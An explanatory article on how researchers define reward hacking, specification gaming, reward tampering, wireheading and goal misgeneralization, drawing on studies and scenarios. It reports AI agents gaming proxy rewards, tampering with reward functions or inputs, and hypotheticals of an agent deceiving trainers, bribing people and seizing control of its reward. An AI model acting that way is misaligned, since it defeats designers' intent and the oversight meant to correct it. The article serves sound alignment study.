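# Reward hacking, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization: what the terms mean and where they divide

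## What do reward hacking, specification gaming, reward tampering and wireheading mean?

Reward hacking, specification gaming, reward tampering and wireheading all name failures in which an AI system does well by some measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. The terms entered AI research at different times and for different purposes, but their meanings overlap and writers often use them interchangeably. Most of the discussion takes place within reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, and uses its vocabulary.

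### Reinforcement learning, proxies and true rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and a reward function assigns numerical scores to its behaviour. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training produces a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions and is separate from the training algorithm. Once the system is in use, the policy can go on acting without a reward function.

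Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they train on a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward that would capture what they want. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a very small example in which the two rewards diverge. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a disposal bin. The proxy reward counts the cells that a sensor does not register as dirty, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin. The robot can therefore raise its proxy reward by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking dirt up and never putting it down. After 500 episodes of training on the proxy reward, the robot's policy scored 23 out of a possible 24 on it but delivered no dirt to the bin, so its true reward was 0.

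### Where the four terms come from

The idea of wireheading goes back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) recount in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the rats quickly became addicted to pressing the button that delivered the current, and even forgot to eat and sleep. The electrode directly supplied the pleasure a rat normally gets from doing something useful to it. Writers on AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, use the word for a machine that stimulates its own reward signal instead of doing what normally earns it. For example, a game-playing program would be wireheading if it interfered with the sensor that counts its score.

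That last example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the usual reference for reward hacking. They introduced the term as a generalization of wireheading, for cases where a designer's objective function has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their running example is an office-cleaning robot, which might close its eyes if it earns reward for seeing no messes, or make more messes if it earns reward for each one it cleans. Another agent might exploit a buffer overflow, a programming error that lets data spill into the wrong part of memory, to give itself an enormous score.

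The 2016 paper used "reward hacking" broadly. The sources it lists include imperfect sensors, complexity, feedback loops and Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain. The paper also lists wireheading, because a physical system has to compute the reward, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions might tamper with that system. The term therefore covers both exploiting a badly written rule and tampering with the system that applies it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, later objected that the definition joins two different behaviours.

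The standard definition of specification gaming comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, which defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a good score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

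"Specification" covers more than reward. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, and their opening examples involve no AI: King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a student who copies homework to get the marks. They also concede that they have no objective way to tell gaming from a welcome new solution, a problem that applies to all of these terms. They place two unexpected solutions on the same spectrum. One is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which people admired. The other came from an agent that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. Whether a surprising solution is gaming depends on what the designer intended, which the designer may never have stated explicitly.

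Reward tampering is the narrowest of the newer terms. Everitt and colleagues define it in terms of the process that delivers reward, which includes an implemented reward function (usually a program on a nearby computer), the sensors that supply its input, and often a way for the user to update it. An agent tampers when it interferes with this process and so weakens the link between the reward it observes and the task. They divide tampering into two types.

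In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the function itself, or the feedback that trains it. Their example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds, where

reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area).

The user wants a diamond weight of +1 and a rock weight of −1. Two floor tiles flip the weights when the agent steps on them. An agent that maximizes observed reward will set both weights to +1 and then gather both rocks and diamonds. In input tampering, the agent leaves the reward function unchanged but falsifies the information that reaches the function. A second version of the grid lets the agent cover its view with fake diamonds. A self-driving car that exploited a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination, and then stopped driving, would also be tampering with its input.

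Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" to mean tampering with the reward program or its output, which makes it a form of reward-function tampering. Input tampering is harder to classify. Their introduction says that reward tampering excludes mere "gaming" of a reward function, yet they later describe input tampering as a variety of gaming. They call it tampering when an agent changes the relation between the world and its observations beyond the intended range, and they allow that an agent may turn its head. A cleaning robot that closes its eyes is presumably outside that range, but only because of what the designer intended. Reward-function tampering depends on a similar choice, because in the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the tiles that hold the weights are like any others until someone declares them part of the reward function.

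### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out to make one of the terms exact. (The conference's website lists the same paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, so the attempt to pin down the word itself goes by two names.) Take a fixed environment and a set of policies. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, which is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

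J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable: raising expected proxy return can never lower expected true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic, [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so it is hackable. The proxy [1, 1, 0] omits the kitchen but is not hackable. If one choice of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, it leads by at least 1, and counting the kitchen can reduce that lead by at most 1, so the two choices can tie in true reward but their order cannot reverse.

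A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) a higher score than the kitchen alone.

The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It also assumes that the policy set contains an open set, which means roughly that it includes policies whose action probabilities can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Under these conditions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case, which makes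 the result sound stronger than it is.

The reason is geometric. Expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of those visit counts. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises expected return under one and lowers it under the other. The set of all policies, including those that act at random, has the required volume. The set of policies within any fixed margin of the best also has it, though this is less obvious, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

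The three-room robot shows how allowing random policies can make a previously safe proxy hackable. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic or do nothing, its expected value is 0.5 on both the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward. If it cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher. For finite sets of policies, such as the set of all policies that never act at random, a second theorem gives the opposite result: as long as two of the policies differ in their visit counts, every reward function has some non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable.

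The definition compares reward functions, regardless of what an agent is trying to do or whether it represents the reward. A proxy can be hackable even if no training run ever reaches the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that the definition is arguably too strict. It is also symmetric, so it counts policies with low proxy reward and very high true reward, even those that optimization would never find, as in their example of a dishwashing agent that solves climate change along the way.

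In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) responded to the strictness of Skalse and colleagues' definition with a rival one. A function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. For example, average vehicle speed correlates with short commutes in normal traffic. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy achieves. This definition excludes the negative of the true reward, which is "hackable" in the sense of Skalse and colleagues but which nobody would choose as a proxy. A mediocre policy that still achieves more true reward than the base policy also does not count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition for some of its results and describes it as the less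 strict of the two.

Laidlaw and colleagues overstate their case against the earlier paper. They say it found that a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. At best, this is true for the set of all randomizing policies. For a robot that picks its rooms without randomizing, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable even though it is not a multiple of the true reward [1, 1, 1].

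### How authors relate the terms

Researchers use different terms even for the boat example. OpenAI described it as a case of a misspecified reward function, Krakovna and colleagues classify it as specification gaming, and Skalse and colleagues open their paper with it as an example of reward hacking.

Many writers, including Dharna, Krakovna and colleagues (2026), treat reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms. They distinguish flawed reward signals from loosely constrained environments, where an agent exploits glitches, but call that boundary fuzzy too, because rewards and constraints together specify the task.

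Others treat reward hacking as the reinforcement-learning case of a wider problem. For Skalse and colleagues, that problem is any optimization of a proxy that goes wrong, as when universities reject their best applicants to look selective. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some authors restrict reward hacking to exploits during training, while others include any exploitation of an evaluation, even after training. They study models after training and use the term "deployment-time specification gaming". Under the training-based definition, Osei's robot, which learned its tricks from a reward signal, would be a clear case of reward hacking, but Osei's title calls it specification gaming.

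Sources differ on whether reward tampering is a form of specification gaming or reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues list it among the challenges of specification gaming. Skalse and colleagues call it a special case of reward hacking, and doubt that the line between tampering and gaming is sharp, since a reward function could in principle penalize tampering whenever its effects show up in the state of the environment. Everitt and colleagues separate the two because they study how to remove an agent's incentive to tamper, and removing it doesn't fix a badly written reward function. The AI company Anthropic also separates them, and presents reward tampering as a more worrying behaviour that specification gaming can develop into. Even if the line is blurred, the distinction is useful for choosing a remedy. Rewriting the reward function helps when an agent exploits a flaw in it, but does little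 against an agent that can change it back.

Recent papers still don't agree on how to use these terms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first equates reward hacking with specification gaming, then lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking, alongside reward tampering and wireheading. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for its first finding, which is about models that received no training on the task. An evidence review from October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, puts a study of specification gaming and a study of reward tampering under the heading "Reward hacking".

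*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, uses the term "reward hacking" most broadly. It treats tampering as the level of reward hacking at which a model alters tests, logs or tools. It also describes specification gaming, reward tampering and goal misgeneralization as "synonymous or closely related" to reward hacking. There is precedent for grouping the first two with reward hacking, but goal misgeneralization fits less well because it refers to systems that learn an unintended goal even though their training feedback was correct.

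## How does goal misgeneralization differ from specification gaming?

The best-known case of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), an agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way.

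The agent earned reward only for reaching the coin, so the reward function had no loophole to exploit. The boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, circled its lagoon because the game gave points for that. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

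Changing the training levels reduced the failure, even with the same reward function. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the levels made the agent far more likely to go for it, and more randomization helped further.

It is less clear what the agent had learned to pursue. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both fit its behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It went straight through all 114 times it reached one, which favours "move right". But their training method used an actor to choose moves and a critic to estimate how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood at the wall, so the actor and critic had learned different proxies.

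The paper originally called this an "objective robustness failure". It took the current name from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), partly to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. But the two papers define it differently.

### Two definitions

For Langosco and colleagues, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and if, on average over its trajectories τ there,

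p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

A trajectory is the record of what the policy did. The right-hand side is the probability of that record if the policy is a "device", meaning a fixed rule for reacting to situations with no goal behind it. The left-hand side is its probability if the policy is an agent pursuing some reward function. Since nobody knows in advance which goal or which rule to test, each side is a weighted sum over many candidates:

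p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here R ranges over possible reward functions, d over possible devices, and the η terms are prior weights. If some goal explains the behaviour better than a goalless rule does, the policy counts as goal-directed, and the low reward shows that the goal is the wrong one.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on small grid mazes, where the possible goals are just the accessible squares. They calculated each policy's negative log probability as an agent and as a device, with lower values meaning more probable. One policy walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be. Its values were 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, so it counts as an agent with the wrong goal. Another policy had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. Its values were 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, which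 makes it a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in large environments the sums become intractable and a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down, so the diagnosis in CoinRun rests on experiments like the one with the permeable wall.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without using the probabilities or assuming reinforcement learning. They count a model as capable of a task if quick tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if it already does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to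 "desire" anything. They call their account of capability provisional.

This version applies to any learning system. In an example that involved no reward function, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

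The definitions differ on agents that have lost the ability to do what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent like theirs might not recognize the coin in an unfamiliar position. If quick tuning could not restore that recognition, the agent would still meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, because it competently pursues something else, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Shah and colleagues' rule seems better if the term is to mean that only the goal went wrong, although it depends heavily on the vague phrase "quick tuning".

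One of their own examples shows both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first, with positive reward for each correct sphere and negative reward for each wrong one. In training it shared the environment with an expert bot that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. Shah and colleagues then changed the test in two ways:

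- They flipped the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is capability misgeneralization.
- They replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, which is goal misgeneralization.

The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information to notice its mistake. By following the anti-expert, it also did worse than an incompetent agent would have, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. Both papers give this as their main reason for treating goal misgeneralization separately from other failures to generalize.

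### Outer and inner alignment

Many writers describe the same contrast as one between outer and inner alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced these terms for the special case where a trained model is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The base objective is the one used to select the model during training. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

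"Risks from Learned Optimization" gave a similar example before the CoinRun experiments. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In these mazes, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to either.

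Shah and colleagues apply the framing to trained systems in general by distinguishing three objectives, following earlier DeepMind work. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind. The design objective is what they use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. If the design objective fails to match the ideal one, Shah and colleagues call the failure outer misalignment and equate it with specification gaming. If the system's revealed objective departs from the design objective, they call it inner misalignment and equate it with goal misgeneralization.

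In specification gaming, the feedback is incorrect because it gives the best score to undesirable behaviour. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but underspecified, because more than one goal fits it.

Training data can be "underspecified" even when it contains information that separates the intended goal from the learned one. In another of their examples, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields for protection against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Apples had earned reward in training and shields never had, but an agent that valued shields too highly still did well over 25 steps, so it could learn the wrong goal.

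Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that goal *misspecification* is often due to under-specification, and attribute goal misgeneralization to limited training data. They mean that a stated goal is open to several interpretations, while Shah and colleagues apply the term to goal misgeneralization, meaning that the training data fits several goals.

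Goal misgeneralization is broader than misaligned mesa-optimization because it doesn't depend on how the model works internally. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Similarly, the CoinRun agent may have only learned reactions to what is on the screen, and its behavior would still be goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues disagree because a mesa-optimizer could pursue the correct objective by unwelcome means, such as a prediction system making self-fulfilling prophecies. They seem to be right, since mesa-optimization describes how a model works, and a model that works that way need not have the wrong goal.

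### One answer with two possible causes

CoinRun is easy to classify because everyone can read its reward function. InstructGPT, which Shah and colleagues also discuss, is harder to classify. OpenAI fine-tuned this language model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

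Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT saw few harmful questions during fine-tuning. "Give an informative answer" would then have fitted the feedback as well as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful", and the model's shoplifting advice would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so the labelers might have preferred this answer. In that case the feedback itself was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labelers had been split, and Shah and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations.

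The model's answer is word for word the same under either explanation. "Specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization" therefore refer to causes of behaviour, and we can't tell which term applies from a transcript without also knowing what the training process rewarded.

### The agent that pursues clicks on "merge"

Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. During training, human programmers review its requests and merge the good ones. The system learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button, and for a long time the best way to do that is to write useful code. Later it hacks into financial systems, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to merge whatever it submits.

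The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization because the feedback during training was sound. It also looks like reward tampering, since the system corrupts the people whose approval used to supply its reward. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that reward tampering "can be thought of as a kind of goal misgeneralization". The designers want the AI to learn the goals people give it, but it learns that controlling the reward mechanism would bring it far more reward. It presumably has no chance to tamper during training and works out the possibility later. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a bear cub that learns to do tricks for fish and, once grown, realizes that it can simply take the fish.

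Yet Bengio and colleagues also argue that tampering is the only correct way for such an AI to generalize, because taking control of the reward mechanism maximizes long-run reward. The two claims are compatible only if they use different standards. Tampering misgeneralizes what the designers wanted but correctly generalizes the goal of getting as much reward as possible, provided that the agent was already pursuing reward.

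The test of whether the agent scores high or low on its training reward also fails for tampering, because the tampered signal is high but the original function would have given a low score. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) notes this ambiguity and puts tampering failures in a third category. That seems the cleanest solution, though Ngo doubts that the category matters much for how bad goals arise, because tampering with the physical machinery of reward is so complex that an agent would probably have to be misaligned already to try it.

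Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2022 paper, later used the pull-request story to criticize the outer/inner distinction itself. In *Categorizing failures as "outer" or "inner" misalignment is often confused* (Shah, 2023), he reports putting two scenarios to a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In one, humans correctly evaluate pull requests throughout training, but after deployment the AI forces people on "human farms" to merge useless code all day. A majority called this outer misalignment. The other scenario adds that the AI already planned this during training and wrote useful code as a trick. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. But it is the same story with one more detail, so if the longer version is clearly an inner failure, the shorter one can't clearly be an outer failure. (The researchers changed their minds fairly quickly once they discussed it.)

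The three-objective scheme does not settle how to classify the farms. They are an inner failure if the design objective is "how well the request implements the feature, as a programmer evaluates it", but an outer failure if it is "the probability that a programmer clicks merge". Both descriptions fit everything that happened in training and differ only on what reward people *would have* given in situations that never came up. A commenter on the post objected that rewards nobody gave had no influence on the trained model, so they are a strange basis for classifying its failures.

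Another approach looks only at the feedback the system actually received. If some of it was bad, the failure is outer. If all of it was good and the system still went wrong in a new situation, the failure is inner. Shah sees one benefit in this version, which is that it suggests correcting the feedback for outer failures and widening the training data for inner ones. The classification still depends on what "good feedback" means. If good feedback only has to reward good outputs, both pull-request scenarios are inner failures. If it also has to withhold reward from good outputs produced for bad reasons, the scenario with the trick becomes an outer failure. Shah likes none of these categorizations and concludes that people should stop sorting arbitrary failures into outer and inner. He still calls CoastRunners a clear case of specification gaming and CoinRun a clear case of goal misgeneralization.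 Turner rejects the split even as a plan for building safe systems, for the reason stated in the title of *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022).

### Are the training levels part of the specification?

Even CoinRun is a clear case of goal misgeneralization only if "specification" means the reward function. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) counted the choice of training environment as part of the specification. By that standard, the designers of the CoinRun experiment specified the task badly by always putting the coin at the end, and the agent did what their specification rewarded. Shah and colleagues (2022), who include Krakovna, use a narrower meaning, in which the design objective is only the function that scores the model and the training data is a separate input to that function.

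John Wentworth had already argued for the broad reading in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). If a policy earns the highest possible reward in training and then behaves badly in deployment, the training objective was poor, because it rated a bad policy as perfect in the training environment. If the policy did not earn the highest possible reward, the optimizer failed to maximize the reward. So with a perfect optimizer, every failure to generalize is an outer failure.

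Critics replied that no training environment matches the real world exactly, so practically every failure after deployment would count as an outer alignment failure. Hubinger objected that outer alignment was meant to concern only the objective function, judged over all the situations a system might meet. Wentworth accepted that these definitions divide the subject reasonably, though he still found the names misleading. Hubinger admitted that the terms had become fuzzy once people, including himself, began applying them to models that may not be optimizers.

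The narrow reading is more useful in practice. CoinRun had no wrong reward to correct, and a different set of levels helped. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023) objects that a failure can have several causes, and suggests that adding a speed bonus to CoinRun's reward might have improved generalization. That seems doubtful, because the coin was always at the end, so running right would have earned the bonus too. But the general point is fair, and it applies more strongly outside games. In *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* (2024), Chris Leong describes an AI that earns reward for correct answers and kidnaps people to make them ask it easy questions. One could blame the reward function for not penalizing kidnapping, or the training process for not teaching something so obvious. Leong proposes deciding in advance what each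 is responsible for.

More recent work still relies on the 2022 definitions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats Langosco and colleagues' definition but puts "correctly" in quotation marks when it says the reward was specified correctly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the idea of underspecified feedback more precise by sorting training levels according to whether they distinguish a true goal from a proxy goal. In a "non-distinguishing" level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there never discourages pursuing the proxy. In a "distinguishing" level, some policies pursue the proxy at the true goal's expense. Skalse and colleagues compared two reward functions across policies in one fixed environment, whereas this scheme compares two goals across levels. All the original CoinRun levels were non-distinguishing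 for "get the coin" and "reach the end", and the distinguishing levels came from the 2 percent with a randomly placed coin. This description holds whether or not the levels count as part of the specification.

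## What does "reward is not the optimization target" claim, and what did critics reply?

An agent that pursues reward has a reason to tamper with it. Many researchers assumed that reinforcement learning produces such agents, since a standard textbook describes the field as learning to "maximize a numerical reward signal". Alex Turner challenged that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research.

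### Three claims under one title

The essay makes three claims that are easy to run together:

- Reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the policy, but that alone doesn't tell us what the finished policy pursues.
- A reward function does not encode a goal. Its effect is to reinforce the computations that led to reward, so that they run more often in similar situations.
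- Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, will probably not value reward primarily. Turner expects them to care about it at most as a weaker, secondary value.

Someone can agree that reward is not, by definition, what an agent pursues and still expect most agents to end up pursuing it. Olli Järviniemi takes roughly this position in a review posted beneath the essay. Järviniemi praises the essay for attacking the assumption that reward is the target by definition, but considers some forms of reward-seeking very likely.

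An agent that does its task well normally collects reward too, so the forecast about values needs a test that separates the two. Turner's example is going out for pizza, where the taste triggers a reward signal in the brain. A "reward optimizer" gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward. This definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. Turner concedes in a footnote that most people would probably take the pleasure without the pizza, but he doubts that pleasure and reward are the same thing in the brain.

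### How a policy-gradient method uses reward

One commenter objected that reward must by definition be what a reinforcement learning agent optimizes. Turner answered with the update rule of a simple policy-gradient method:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × R(τ) ]

Here θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy π, and J(θ) is the policy's average total reward. R(τ) is the total reward from one run τ, and aₜ and sₜ are the action and the situation at step t. After a rewarded run, the algorithm changes the parameters to make each action more probable in the situation where the policy took it, and a larger reward produces a larger change. Reward enters only as a multiplier on the update, so the policy need not receive it as an input or represent it.

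The same rule moves the parameters towards higher average reward, so the training *algorithm* can fairly be said to optimize reward. Another commenter therefore proposed distinguishing the algorithm's optimization target from the policy's, and dropping the phrase "the agent's" target, which could mean either. The commenter disliked Turner's title because it implies that there is only one target. This distinction seems to settle the dispute over definitions, since it lets both sides say what they mean, but it leaves open what the policy will pursue.

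In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting", which includes the algorithms REINFORCE and PPO. Policy gradient algorithms, like the rule above, directly adjust the probabilities of actions. A model-free algorithm tries actions and reinforces those that led to reward, without using a model of the environment to predict results and plan ahead. A model-based algorithm might instead search through possible futures for the one with the most reward.

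### Why Turner expects agents to value other things

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press reinforces whatever led to the action, presumably something like "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates and considers pressing it. It can predict that this would make it press the button more often in future, but its training has given it no reason to want that. Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove the suggestion of pleasure.

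Turner does describe a way for a reward optimizer to develop. If an agent already acts on thoughts like "this will be rewarding", and reward follows, training will strengthen those thoughts. But a robot that works in a blue room could just as well think "if I put the trash away, the wall will be blue", and nobody expects it to become obsessed with blue walls. (Turner revised this answer in 2025 because language models may bring thoughts about reward with them from earlier training.)

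One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care primarily about fitness, so selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it. Training also selects equally for whatever accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, which is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. CoinRun had the same ambiguity between the coin and the end of the level. The argument shows only that selection doesn't favour reward optimizers in such a case, not that they won't arise.

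Limited exploration is another reason an agent may not come to seek reward. Some algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of estimated values for every state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world is extremely rewarding, its value eventually reaches the agent's present location in the table, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself, so real agents won't explore so thoroughly. An agent that never tries wireheading never receives the update that would reinforce it. If the agent might hit the reward button by accident early in training, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences.

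By then, the agent should have its own reasons to avoid the button. A robot that cares about putting trash away can work out that pressing the button would make it care about the button and so put away less trash. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for the same reason. But Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, notes that such an AI would probably still want control of the button so that nobody could change its values, which could look just like reward tampering to an observer.

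### Wireheading and the outer/inner split

Turner concludes that wireheading was never a likely outcome of reinforcement learning, unless someone can explain how thoughts about obtaining reward would come to dominate an agent's decisions. He also advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize, because the agent they train probably won't maximize the objective they specify.

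The December 2022 essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* develops this advice into a case against the outer/inner framing. It criticizes the plan to write an objective that captures what people want, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing that objective.

Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the objective is a smart person's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. If inner alignment succeeds completely, the AI cares about the estimate, not about diamonds. It will then look for plans that fool the person, and Turner is 95 percent confident that objectives of this kind have flaws that would let it do so. The designers would have to make the objective robust against a superintelligence trying to exploit it. Turner would rather train the AI to care about diamonds directly.

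On this view, the reward function doesn't have to describe the goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the goal. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves.

Turner's other evidence comes from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximizing the activity of his brain's reward system, so his loyalty to his friends is an inner alignment failure relative to that system. If all human values arose this way, complete inner alignment would rule out the only process known to have produced them. Turner also cites a woman who received an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and could control the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic, spent whole days on it and neglected her family, much like the rats that Olds and Milner studied.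 Turner uses the case to show that human reward circuitry is not a safe objective to maximize. The case also shows that other values don't reliably protect someone who has already tried the stimulation, which supports the advice to keep the reward button out of reach.

Turner guesses that the evidence from humans amounts to about one bit, which would double the odds against the outer/inner approach. That is modest support for such a sweeping conclusion. He also accepts that thinking of training as optimization for reward is fine in some settings, such as chess, where one can simply reward winning. He cites Rohin Shah, who compares the two views to Newtonian and quantum mechanics, where the simpler theory is useful as long as people remember that it is an approximation. People can still use "outer" and "inner" to describe failures, although Shah has separate objections to that.

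### Would training favour agents that seek reward?

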